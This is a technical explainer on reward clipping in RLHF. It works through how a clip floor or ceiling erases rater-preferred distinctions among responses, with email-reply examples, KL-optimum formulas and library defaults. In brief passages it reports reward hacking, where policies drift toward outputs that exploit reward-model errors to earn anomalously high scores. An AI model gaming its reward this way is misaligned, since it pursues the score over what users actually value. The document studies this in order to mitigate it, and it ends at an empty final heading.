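# Reward Clipping in RLHF: What It Does to the Signal from Low-Utility Responses

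## How RLHF turns comparisons into a reward, and where clipping enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of which outputs are better. It suits goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a rule, such as a helpful tone. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is now one part of post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes two other stages: instruction tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the answer.

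No program can check a response for tone, tact or usefulness, so RLHF uses a second model, called a reward model, to score responses. Developers fit the reward model to human comparisons, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Reward clipping is a small change between these two steps. It raises any score below a floor to the floor and lowers any score above a ceiling to the ceiling. All responses that scored below the floor then get the same reward, even if raters clearly preferred some of them to others.

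### One prompt and four responses

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives a good and a poor answer to a student who asks a chatbot how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The good answer is a polite draft that apologises, gives a reason and promises a new date. The poor one is advice to plead lack of time and let the professor cope. We add two invented responses, a one-line apology with no date and advice to ignore the email.

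Each candidate is called an alternative, and a model's policy π gives the probability that it produces each one. A real model can produce far more than four responses to a prompt, but four are enough to show the arithmetic.

Each user also has a utility u for each alternative, a number from 0 to 1 for how much they value it. Nobody observes these numbers. We assume for now that all users have the same utilities of 0.9 for the full draft, 0.7 for the one-line apology, 0.3 for the brush-off and 0.1 for the advice to ignore the email.

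### From comparisons to a learned reward

Human raters see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The pairs come from a comparison distribution μ, in practice often the outputs of earlier models.

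A rater's choice is partly noise. The usual description of that noise is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score r and sets

P(x beats y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 4 gives it 98%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the rater perceives each score with a random error and picks the response that seems better. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the probability of winning is exactly σ of the score gap.

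For an individual user, the scores are β times the utilities, so the user picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The factor β, the Bradley–Terry temperature, measures how reliably the user picks the response they value more. But choices without any noise reveal only the direction of a preference and not its strength, as Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. With β = 5, users in the example pick the full draft over the one-line apology 73% of the time, and the brush-off over the advice to ignore the email just as often, because the utility gap is 0.2 in both cases.

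Developers know neither β nor u. They have only the recorded choices, and they look for the scores that make those choices most probable. This maximum-likelihood fit chooses r to maximise

Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

over all comparisons. In a language-model pipeline r is a neural network. Liu and colleagues describe the usual construction: take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach a new one that returns a single number. If training touches only that last layer, the fit is a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

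The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the fit. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that when every response wins at least once against every other, best-fitting scores exist and are unique up to an added constant. Fixing the score of one reference response determines the constant, though any other convention would work as well.

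With enough comparisons from users who share one utility function, the fit recovers r = βu plus a constant. In the example, βu is 4.5, 3.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and choosing the constant so that the scores average zero gives learned rewards of 2, 1, −1 and −2. These rewards scale with β. If the same users had the same utilities but chose with β = 10, the rewards would be 4, 2, −2 and −4.

### When users disagree

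Real users have different utility functions, but the fitted reward model gives each response a single score. Gölz and colleagues describe this score as the utility of a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain the pooled choices. Those tastes can differ from the average tastes of real users.

Suppose the only responses are the full draft and the one-line apology, and β is still 5. 30% of users value the draft at 1 and the apology at 0, while the other 70% value the apology at 0.2 and the draft at 0. The draft's average utility is 0.30, more than twice the apology's 0.14. Users in the minority pick the draft 99.3% of the time and users in the majority pick it 26.9% of the time, so it wins 48.6% of comparisons overall. Its fitted reward is therefore about 0.06 lower than the apology's. This happens because σ flattens as the difference in utility grows. The minority's preference is five times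 as strong as the majority's, but it moves the chance of a win only about twice as far from 50% (49 points against 23).

With more than two responses the compromise follows a known voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a randomly chosen user prefers the response to another one drawn from μ. At the best fit, the derivative of the likelihood with respect to each score is zero, which forces

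Borda(y) = the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over responses z drawn from μ.

The right-hand side rises whenever r(y) rises, so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can score every response separately, so an actual reward model will match the Borda ranking only roughly. Halpern and colleagues add that the Borda rule favors broad acceptability over strong support, as happened with the full draft above. Many pipelines also reduce several raters' votes to one majority label before the fit. This replaces the Borda rule with Copeland's, which counts the head-to-head majority votes a response wins.

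Before any clipping, the learned reward tracks utility closely when users agree but can rank responses in the wrong order when they disagree. Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss of average utility as a worst-case ratio called distortion.

### Training the policy on the reward

The second half of RLHF changes the policy so that its average learned reward rises. With nothing to hold it back, the policy would end up putting all its probability on the top-scoring response. It could also drift towards responses that the reward model scores too highly by mistake. Developers therefore tie it to a reference policy π_ref, the model as it stood before RLHF. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

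KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves probability towards responses that π_ref rarely produced.

The regularised objective charges a price λ for each unit of divergence:

maximise E_π[r] − λ·KL(π‖π_ref).

The constrained objective sets a budget τ instead:

maximise E_π[r] subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ τ.

Training code typically uses the regularised form. Gölz and colleagues use the constrained form because it lets them compare methods on equal terms, and they prove that the two have the same solutions. Suppose π_λ maximises the regularised objective, and let τ = KL(π_λ‖π_ref). Any policy whose KL divergence from π_ref is at most τ has a penalty no larger than that of π_λ. Such a policy can't have a higher reward, because it would then score higher than π_λ on the regularised objective. So π_λ also solves the constrained problem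 with limit τ. Conversely, every solution of the constrained problem solves the regularised one for some λ between zero and infinity.

The λ that matches a given budget τ depends on the reward and on π_ref, so a developer who changes the reward but keeps λ the same will generally get a policy at a different distance from π_ref.

The regularised problem has an exact solution. Let Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/λ) and define

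π_λ(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/λ) / Z.

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = λ·log(π_λ(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ·log Z. Putting this expression for r into the objective turns it into

λ·log Z − λ·KL(π‖π_λ).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_λ, so π_λ is the only optimal policy. It satisfies π_λ(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/λ), which weights each response's reference probability by a factthat grows exponentially with its reward.

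If π_ref gives each of the four responses a probability of 25% and λ = 1, the rewards 2, 1, −1 and −2 lead to probabilities of 69.6%, 25.6%, 3.5% and 1.3%. This policy has a KL divergence of 0.61 from the reference, so a budget of τ = 0.61 would give the same policy. Dividing by the normaliser Z cancels any constant added to r, so the arbitrary constant in the learned reward has not affected the policy so far.

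A language model has too many possible responses to enumerate, so training approaches π_λ by sampling. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), generates responses, scores them, and raises the probability of those that scored higher than expected. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), fits the policy to the comparisons in one step. Gölz and colleagues show that DPO reaches the same optimum in their setting. Reward clipping doesn't apply to DPO because it never computes a separate reward score.

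### The clipped reward

Reward clipping replaces r(y) with

min(max(r(y), r_min), r_max),

where r_min is the floor and r_max the ceiling. With a floor of −0.5 and a ceiling of 2.5, the example becomes:

| Response | Utility u | Learned reward r | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full draft | 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
| One-line apology | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Brush-off | 0.3 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Advice to ignore the email | 0.1 | −2 | −0.5 |

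No part of the pipeline can observe a response's utility to the user. The learned reward summarises raters' choices, on a scale that depends on β and with a chosen zero point. The policy trains only on the clipped reward. Raters preferred the brush-off to the advice to ignore the email in 73% of comparisons, which the reward model represented as a gap of 1. Clipping reduces that gap to 0, the value it would have if raters had split evenly. The added constant that sets the zero point matters only once rewards are clipped, because it determines which rewards fall below the floor of −0.5.

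*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes a version used in practice, which subtracts the average reward of the current batch of responses, divides by the standard deviation, and clips the result to a range from −δ to δ. These steps were meant to stabilise training, because without such measures PPO had drifted towards a few fixed response patterns that earned anomalously high scores. Theorists have since studied the clipped version, among them Oko, Ulichney and colleagues in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*.

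### Two other kinds of clipping in the same loop

The word "clipping" causes some confusion because PPO has its own clip. The section of *Back to Basics* (2024) titled "Clipping is Rarely Necessary in RLHF" is about PPO's clip, not reward clipping.

PPO's clip acts on the ratio ρ between the probability that the new policy gives a sampled output and the probability under the old policy, the one that generated the current batch. The algorithm maximises

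min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where the advantage A measures how much better the output did than expected and ε is a small number. For a good output the objective stops rising once ρ passes 1 + ε. For a poor one it stops rising once ρ falls below 1 − ε. Either way the update gains nothing by going further until a new batch arrives and the old policy resets. In the *Back to Basics* experiments this clip took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it if anything helped slightly. The ratio clip limits the size of a step and leaves the scores alone. Under it the brush-off and the advice to ignore the email keep their rewards of −1 and −2, and over many batches they can still settle at different probabilities.

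A further clip acts on the KL penalty. Training estimates the divergence from samples, using the log-ratio log π(y) − log π_ref(y), whose average over the policy's own responses equals KL(π‖π_ref). Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, explain that rare samples with extreme log-ratios can destabilise training, so a popular remedy is to clip each log-ratio to a fixed range. This changes the objective, because once a response's log-ratio reaches the top of the range, its penalty stops growing however much further the policy drifts. Collecting more data does not remove this mismatch with the unclipped objective. The clip changes only the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and every response keeps its own reward.

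Reward clipping is different because it erases distinctions that raters made. In the experiments in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), capping the reward from above reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in the reward model. But it also gave the best responses the same reward as acceptable ones, and in some cases the results were worse than with no cap. Clipping from below also erases distinctions, though among responses that few people want. In the example, the unclipped optimum gave 3.5% to one of the two worst responses and 1.3% to the other.

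## Where the floor is set, and which responses fall below it

In the email example, a floor of −0.5 gave the brush-off and the advice to ignore the email the same reward. That result depended on setting the average of the four learned rewards to zero, a convention the raters' choices don't require. With a different zero point, the same floor could have tied other responses, or none.

### How the zero point decides which responses tie

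Without clipping, as the previous section showed, an added constant affects neither the fit nor the best policy. Raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so this constant can even differ from one prompt to the next. Clipped rewards behave differently. For any constant c,

clip(r + c, r_min, r_max) = clip(r, r_min − c, r_max − c) + c.

Adding a constant c to every reward before clipping is equivalent to lowering both ends of the clipping range by c and then adding c to the clipped reward. The final addition has no effect on the policy, but the change in range does. Which responses fall below the floor therefore depends on both the floor and the zero point of the reward.

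Suppose the developer has a model answer to the student's question that is identical to the full draft, and gives it a reward of zero. The table applies the range −0.5 to 2.5 to the same learned rewards under both conventions.

| Response | Reward, average set to 0 | After clipping | Reward, full draft set to 0 | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full draft | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| One-line apology | 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
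| Brush-off | −1 | −0.5 | −3 | −0.5 |
| Advice to ignore the email | −2 | −0.5 | −4 | −0.5 |

Raters prefer the one-line apology to the brush-off 88% of the time, but the second convention gives both a reward of −0.5. If π_ref gives each response a probability of 25% and λ = 1, the best policy produces the full draft 65% of the time under the first convention and 35% under the second, compared with 70% under both without clipping. Setting the worst response to zero would give rewards of 4, 3, 1 and 0 before clipping. No response would then reach the floor, and the ceiling would give the two best responses the same reward.

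Whether a response falls below the floor also depends on the scale of the rewards. With the average at zero, a floor of −3 affects none of the four responses when β = 5. If the same users chose more reliably, with β = 10, the advice to ignore the email would have a reward of −4 and fall below that floor, although its utility would still be 0.1.

### Common choices of zero point

An anchor is a rule for choosing the zero point. The simplest one subtracts the average reward over a fixed dataset of prompts and responses. The floor then lies a set distance below that average, and another model may have written the dataset's responses. This takes a single calculation before training, but it applies the same constant to every prompt.

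Another anchor is the average reward under the reference policy. A developer can estimate it for each prompt by sampling several responses from π_ref and averaging their rewards. Zero then represents the model's typical quality on that prompt before RLHF. This requires extra sampling, and the average is noisy when there are only a few samples.

If each prompt has a reference answer with a reward of zero, the Bradley–Terry model implies that a response with reward r beats the reference answer with probability σ(r). The floor therefore corresponds to a win rate, and a floor of −0.5 affects every response that would win less than 38% of comparisons with the reference answer. The one-line apology beats the full draft only 27% of the time, so it falls below the floor in the table. With a better reference answer, more responses would fall below the floor.

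Most open-source PPO implementations for RLHF instead standardise the reward with a running mean and standard deviation before the update, according to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025). *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* recommends PPO-max, which keeps historical records of the mean and variance and clips the standardised reward. The paper generally advises keeping the clip loose.

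A running anchor moves as the policy improves. Suppose training uses only the email prompt and clips standardised rewards to the range from −2 to 2. At the start, each of the four responses has a probability of 25%, so the mean reward is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.58. The floor corresponds to a learned reward of −3.2, and all four responses lie above it. Once the policy reaches the unclipped optimum from the previous section, the mean is 1.59 and the standard deviation is 0.78. If the running statistics reflect the new policy, the floor corresponds to a learned reward of about 0.04. The brush-off and the advice to ignore the email now receive the same clipped reward, although neither their learned rewards nor the raters' opinions have changed.

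Some systems set no floor on rewards. *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (2024), on training image generators, subtracts a moving average from the reward and divides by the moving 90th percentile of the difference. It then caps the result at 1 but sets no lower limit, so the worst images can still receive different rewards. In other systems, the task itself sets the lower limit. The task rewards in *VinePPO* (2024) already lie between 0 and 1, and the training code leaves them unchanged.

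### One floor for many prompts

A single global floor affects prompts differently. Suppose a second student asks for an obscure proof, and the model can produce only four weak attempts. Their learned rewards are −4, −5, −7 and −8, with the same gaps as in the email example. Clipping rewards to between −3 and 3 leaves the email responses unchanged but gives all four proofs −3. On both prompts, raters prefer the best response to the worst 98% of the time. The policy learns this preference for the email, but for the proof, the equal rewards give no incentive to move away from the reference policy.

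Comparisons within a prompt contain no information about how its responses rate against those to another prompt, so they give no basis for assigning lower rewards to hard prompts. A neural reward model still assigns each prompt some overall reward level, because it uses the same weights for all of them. That level depends on how the network happens to generalise, and the raters' choices cannot be used to check or correct it. Even a correct level would not help the policy, which must answer whichever prompt it receives, however hard.

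The average reward can vary a good deal between prompt sets and over the course of training. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) used one reward model to score the same policy on two sets of prompts after one round of training with DPO. The average rewards were −4.50 on held-out prompts similar to the training prompts and −6.02 on prompts from AlpacaEval, a public benchmark. Two rounds later, the averages had risen to −2.33 and −0.02, respectively. These experiments did not clip rewards, but a fixed floor at −5 would have been below the held-out average and above the AlpacaEval average after the first round, and below both after the third.

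Subtracting each prompt's average reward avoids the problem in the proof example, where both prompts would then have rewards of 2, 1, −1 and −2. If the sampled rewards for a prompt average zero, at least one is zero or higher, so a negative floor can't make them all equal unless they already were. This can still happen when a reference answer is the zero point. For example, if all four attempts score more than 3 points below an expert's proof, a floor of −3 gives them all the same reward.

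Reward levels can differ even within one response. *Segmenting Text* splits responses into short passages and rewards each one. Opening passages, often greetings, tend to get lower rewards than later ones, so the paper normalises rewards by position in the response. With one anchor for all positions, openings would fall below a floor, and so receive identical rewards, more often than the passages that answer the question.

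### Clip ranges in open-source libraries

Open-source RLHF libraries don't agree on whether to clip rewards. OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide*, written for version 0.10.2, gives a default range of −10 to 10 for raw rewards and offers running normalisation as an option. This range has no effect when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, as in the guide's sample code, but it can affect a learned reward. With an average like the −6.02 above, a typical response is only about four points above the floor.

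Several algorithms in OpenRLHF compare each response with the average for its prompt, but this does not solve the problem of hard prompts because the library clips the rewards first. If every response to a prompt has hit the floor, subtracting their average leaves zero for each.

The *PPO Trainer* guide for version 0.11.4 of Hugging Face's TRL library lists a reward-clip setting, `score_clip`, which is off by default, as are reward scaling and normalisation. The PPO trainer in version 1.9.0, now in the library's experimental section, no longer has a reward-clip setting. The *get_rewards_ppo* function in version 0.5 of PyTorch's torchtune library has no argument for a clipping range either.

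DeepSpeed-Chat, Microsoft's RLHF code, clips the reward-model score to a symmetric range around zero, as shown in the function that a GitHub user, CZH-THU, quotes in *Compute_rewards in PPO*. Each token's reward includes a KL penalty, and the function adds the clipped score to the reward for the last token of the response. The KL penalty is not clipped, so it still penalizes a response at the floor for its distance from the reference policy.

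A setting with "clip" in its name may not clip rewards. An example configuration for another library, verl, has two such settings that leave rewards unchanged. `clip_ratio`, set to 0.2, is PPO's limit on the probability ratio, and `grad_clip`, set to 1.0, limits the size of the gradient.

There seems to be no published figure for the share of rewards that clipping changes in a real training run. Hugging Face logs the fraction of policy and value updates that are clipped, but not the fraction of rewards. OpenRLHF's listed metrics include reward statistics but not this fraction.

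Counting the sampled responses whose reward lands exactly on the floor would understate how many possible responses receive that same reward, because a trained policy seldom produces poor ones. In the running-mean example, two of the four responses end up below the floor, but the policy produces them less than 5% of the time.

### The Atari precedent

Reward clipping is older than RLHF for language models. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained the same learning algorithm on dozens of Atari games, which have very different scoring scales. They replaced every increase in score with 1 and every decrease with −1. This let them use one learning rate for all the games, but the agent could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones.

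Hado van Hasselt and colleagues objected in 2016 that clipping changes the task. An agent with clipped rewards learns to collect rewards often, however small. In Ms. Pac-Man a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but after clipping each counts as 1. Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed rescaling the learning targets during training, which keeps the difference in value between pellets and ghosts.

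Atari rewards have a natural zero, which means that the score did not change. Clipping them to the range from −1 to 1 therefore never turns a gain into a loss or makes the two equal. A learned reward has no natural zero, so the sign of a response's reward depends on the anchor. Unlike the Atari clip, which gave small and large gains the same reward, a floor in RLHF gives poor responses the same reward as worse ones.

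### Why theory papers assume bounded rewards

Many theoretical papers on RLHF also limit rewards to a range, but they do so because large gaps in reward are hard to estimate from comparisons. Chen and colleagues, for example, assume that the true reward lies between −R_max/2 and R_max/2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response whose reward is 8 points higher loses about once in 3,000 comparisons, and one whose reward is 9 points higher loses about once in 8,100. Telling these gaps apart takes thousands of comparisons, and each extra point multiplies the number needed by roughly e, or 2.7.

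The error in an estimated reward approximately equals the error in the win rate divided by the slope of σ at the true gap. For large gaps, that slope shrinks like e^(−gap). Chen and colleagues report that all earlier bounds on the number of comparisons needed in online RLHF, where raters judge new responses during training, contained a factor exponential in R_max. Some researchers had conjectured that this factor was unavoidable.

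The algorithm in their paper, SE-POPO, avoids it by changing the opponent. It trains in stages and uses the policy from each stage as the source of comparison responses in the next. As the opponent improves, the gaps shrink to a size at which comparisons are informative again. To come within ε of the best reward, the algorithm needs a number of comparisons proportional to

d·R_max^7·log(N/δ)/ε²,

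up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features in an assumed linear model of preferences, N is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the allowed probability of failure.

Ignoring constants, R_max^7 is larger than e^(R_max) until R_max passes about 21.5, so the theoretical advantage appears only for very wide reward ranges. The measured gain was modest. After three rounds, SE-POPO won 73.3% of comparisons on held-out prompts, against 72.4% for repeated DPO.

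The scale of the reward still matters when its range is fixed at 1. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) assume a true reward between 0 and 1. They prove that the optimal policy's probability for any response is within a factor of exp(1/λ) of the reference probability, where λ is the KL weight. Their bound on the total loss during online learning includes the same factor, so it grows exponentially as λ falls. In their Bradley–Terry setting, the reward range also means that no response can beat another more than 73% of the time. Chen and colleagues point out that in practice one response often beats another almost every time.

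These assumptions do not change any rewards. If the true reward lies within the assumed range, a method can recover every difference between responses with enough comparisons. Clipping removes differences after the reward model has learned them, so more comparisons cannot restore them.

Clipping leaves rewards unchanged only when the clipping range is wide enough and in the right place. When all users share one utility function, the learned reward is βu plus a constant, so the rewards for one prompt span at most β. A clipping range at least β wide can therefore leave all the rewards for that prompt unchanged, but only if the anchor places them all inside the range.

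## What the clipped objective optimises

When the clipping range is too narrow or badly placed, several responses to the same prompt get the same reward, the floor. The reward no longer separates them, so only the KL penalty affects how the policy divides probability among them, and it favours the proportions they had under the reference policy.

### Why poor responses return to their reference ratios

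Let r_c be the clipped reward and π_c the policy that maximises E_π[r_c] − λ·KL(π‖π_ref). The exact solution from the first section holds for any reward, so π_c(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r_c(y)/λ). Dividing this expression for a response y by the same expression for a response z cancels the normaliser:

π_c(y)/π_c(z) = (π_ref(y)/π_ref(z)) · exp((r_c(y) − r_c(z))/λ).

If both learned rewards lie below the floor, both clipped rewards equal r_min. The exponential is then 1, and the two responses keep the probability ratio they had under π_ref. The same holds for two responses with rewards above the ceiling. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) express the relation in logarithms, with the policy's log-odds equal to the reference log-odds plus the reward gap divided by λ. With λ = 1, a reward gap of 4 multiplies the odds by about 55, and a gap of 0 leaves them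 unchanged.

A second proof doesn't need the formula for the optimum. Let F be the set of responses at or below the floor and m the total probability that a policy gives them. The expected clipped reward depends on m but not on how the policy divides m within F. The KL divergence splits into two parts. One is the divergence that remains if F counts as a single response, and the other is

m · KL(π(·|F) ‖ π_ref(·|F)),

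where π(·|F) is the policy's distribution given that it produces something in F. Only this second part depends on the division, and it is zero when the division matches π_ref. Any other division adds to the penalty and gains no reward.

The group as a whole can still lose probability. In the email example, π_ref gave each of the four responses 25%. With a floor of −0.5 and λ = 1, the brush-off and the advice to ignore the email fall to 5.4% each, compared with 3.5% and 1.3% without the floor.

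### An example with three responses

The effect is larger when the reference policy often produces the worst response. Suppose there are three responses and λ = 1.

| Response | π_ref | Learned reward | Optimal policy, no clipping | Optimal policy, floor of −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.1 | 1 | 0.866 | 0.691 |
| Poor | 0.3 | −2 | 0.129 | 0.103 |
| Worst | 0.6 | −6 | 0.005 | 0.206 |

Without clipping, the weights π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)) are 0.2718, 0.0406 and 0.0015, which sum to 0.3139. The floor changes only the last weight, from 0.6·e^(−6) to 0.6·e^(−2), which is 0.0812. This raises the sum to 0.3936, and dividing each weight by the new sum gives the last column.

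The probability of the worst response rises from 0.5% to 21%. The odds of the poor response against the worst one fall from 27:1 to 1:2, which is their ratio under π_ref. The probability of the good response also falls, from 87% to 69%, although its reward is unchanged.

After clipping, the two bad responses act as one response with a reference probability of 0.9 and a reward of −2. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the normaliser for rewards that take only two values. Here it makes the highest attainable value of the clipped objective

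λ·log(0.1·e^(1/λ) + 0.9·e^(−2/λ)),

or −0.93 for λ = 1. The learned reward of −6 has dropped out. The policy would be the same if the worst response had a learned reward of −3 or −300.

Part of the change comes from holding λ fixed, which leaves the clipped policy closer to the reference. Its KL divergence is 1.00, against 1.74 for the unclipped policy. Lowering λ to 0.69 would match the unclipped divergence. The clipped optimum would then give the good response a probability of 89.5%, the poor one 3.5% and the worst one 7.0%. The good response would be slightly more common than without clipping, but the worst would be about 15 times as common. The average learned reward would be 0.41, compared with 0.58 for the unclipped policy.

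### When a lower KL weight makes the floor harmless

With λ = 0.25, by contrast, the floor barely lowers the probability of the good response, from 99.998% to 99.994%. The odds between the two bad responses change even more than before, from about 4,400,000:1 to 1:2, but the worst response still appears only about 4 times in 100,000.

What matters is how much probability the good responses can take away from the floor group. Let p_F be the reference probability of the floor group. Suppose that some other responses, with reference probability p_g, have clipped rewards at least Δ above the floor. The formula for the optimum then gives

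π_c(F) ≤ (p_F/p_g)·exp(−Δ/λ).

In the example, p_F/p_g is 9 and Δ is 3, so the bound is 9·e^(−12), or about 0.006%. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out that multiplying the reward and the KL weight by the same positive factor leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Δ/λ is therefore the useful measure of how far a good response stands above the floor, since a reward gap means little without λ.

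The exponential can't help much if the reference policy almost never produces a good response. The good response's reference probability might be one in a million, for example, with the poor and worst responses still in the ratio 1:2, λ still at 0.25 and the rewards unchanged. The unclipped policy then gives the good response 33%, the poor one 67% and the worst one practically nothing. With the floor at −2, they get 14%, 29% and 57%. The floor removes the difference in learned reward that would have moved the model from the worst response to the poor one.

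A KL budget limits the probability of the good response in a similar way. In a proof about a different failure of RLHF, Gölz and colleagues show that with a budget of 1, no policy can give a response of small reference probability ε a probability above 2/log(1/ε). If ε is one in a million, this limit is less than 15%. The other responses must then keep at least 85% of the probability, and if they all lie below the floor, the policy divides it among them in the same proportions as π_ref.

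A ceiling behaves differently as λ falls. In the email example, a ceiling of 1 gives the full draft and the one-line apology the same reward. With λ = 1, each gets 46%, whereas the unclipped policy gave the full draft 70%. Lowering λ moves both towards 50%, while without the ceiling the full draft would approach 100%. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the corresponding result for answers that are either valid or invalid. As the KL weight goes to zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference model restricted to valid answers, with their relative proportions unchanged. This is useful for binary rewards because it preserves the variety of correct answers. But when a ceiling gives the same reward to responses that raters ranked differently, the policy also keeps the reference model's proportion of worse responses to better ones.

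### A bound on the loss

The cost of the floor depends on how far it raised the rewards of the responses that the clipped policy actually produces. Let

t(y) = max(r_min − r(y), 0)

be the amount by which the floor raises the reward of y, also written (r_min − r(y))₊. Let J be the regularised objective with the learned reward and J_c the one with the clipped reward. With a floor and no ceiling, every policy satisfies

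J(π) = J_c(π) − E_π[t].

Let π_λ be the unclipped optimum, as before. The loss from training on the clipped reward is then

J(π_λ) − J(π_c) = [J_c(π_λ) − J_c(π_c)] − E_{π_λ}[t] + E_{π_c}[t].

The bracket is at most zero because π_c maximises J_c. The next term can only lower the total, since t is never negative. This leaves

J(π_λ) − J(π_c) ≤ E_{π_c}[(r_min − r)₊].

In the three-response example with λ = 1, only the worst response lies strictly below the floor, by 4 points. The clipped policy produces it with probability 0.206, so the bound on the loss is 0.83. The clipped policy has an average learned reward of −0.75 and a KL divergence of 1.00, so it scores −1.76 on J. The unclipped optimum scores −1.16, so the actual loss is 0.60.

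The first section showed that a policy π falls short of the best value of J by exactly λ·KL(π‖π_λ). Working out that divergence for π_c gives an exact expression,

loss = E_{π_c}[t] − λ·log(Z_c/Z),

where Z and Z_c are the normalisers without and with the floor. In the example the second term is 0.23, which accounts for the gap between the bound and the loss. With λ = 0.25 the bound is 0.00015 and the loss 0.00014.

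The position of the floor makes a large difference. These figures are again for λ = 1.

| Floor | Probability of the worst response | Loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0 | 0 |
| −4 | 3.4% | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| −2 | 20.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| −1 | 36.6% | 1.36 | 2.01 |
| 1 | 60.0% | 2.94 | 5.10 |

A developer can estimate the bound after training by logging each sampled response's reward before and after clipping and averaging the difference. They can also roughly estimate the loss before training. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses the fact that the best value of the regularised objective is λ·log E_{π_ref}[exp(r/λ)], which one can estimate by sampling from π_ref alone. The same samples, suitably weighted, also give an estimate of E_{π_c}[t]. But if only one response in a million is good, a thousand samples will almost certainly include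 no good ones, and the estimate will be badly off.

A ceiling adds a second term to the bound, E_{π_λ}[(r − r_max)₊]. This expectation is over the unclipped optimum because a ceiling does harm by making the clipped policy produce good responses too rarely. Estimates of this harm based on logs from the clipped run can therefore be too low.

More data does not remove the loss, because the calculation already assumes the learned rewards are exact. The loss is in units of the learned reward, not average utility.

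### When every response is below the floor

In the last row of the table, the floor equals the reward of the good response, so all three responses have the same clipped reward and the policy returns to π_ref. The policy also returns to π_ref whenever every reachable response has a reward below the floor. A response is reachable if π_ref gives it a positive probability, since producing any other response would make the KL divergence infinite.

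*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves this for rewards that mark each answer as a success or a failure. If all reachable answers fail, or all succeed, the reward is constant over all allowed policies, so the KL term alone determines the optimum, which is π_ref. The same happens with the hard proof from the previous section, where clipping raises the learned rewards of −4, −5, −7 and −8 to the floor of −3. If π_ref gives each attempt 25%, so does the regularised optimum for any λ above zero, because there is no reward difference for a lower λ to magnify.

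The constrained objective has no such fallback. Every policy has an expected clipped reward of −3, so every policy within the KL budget is optimal. With a budget of 0.61, for example, a policy can give the four proofs probabilities of 70%, 26%, 3.5% and 1.3%, from best to worst, or the same probabilities in reverse order. The average learned rewards of these two policies are about −4.4 and −7.6, but both are optimal under the clipped objective. Which policy the solver returns depends on how it breaks ties.

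The two objectives are still equivalent, but only because Gölz and colleagues allow λ to be zero. The KL penalty then disappears, so all these policies also tie in the regularised problem. A theorem about the constrained objective with clipped rewards therefore needs a tie-breaking rule. Choosing the policy with the smallest KL divergence gives π_ref, whereas a worst-case analysis might assume that the solver returns the worst policy in the budget.

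The two objectives can behave very differently when rewards are nearly tied. Suppose the best proof has a learned reward of −2.99, just above the floor, and the other three stay below it. With λ = 1, the regularised objective raises the best proof's probability from 25% to 25.2%. The constrained objective with a budget of 0.61 raises it to 78%, because it does not penalise use of the budget and so uses all of it even when the only available gain is 0.01. The other three proofs share the remaining 22% equally, which preserves their reference ratios.

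Ties can also occur at the top. If several responses are at the ceiling and the budget is large enough to move all the probability onto them, the constrained objective has the same value for every division of that probability that fits within the budget. These ties don't occur when the budget is binding, because departing from the reference ratios then uses budget that could instead raise the reward.

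### The reward that the policy reveals

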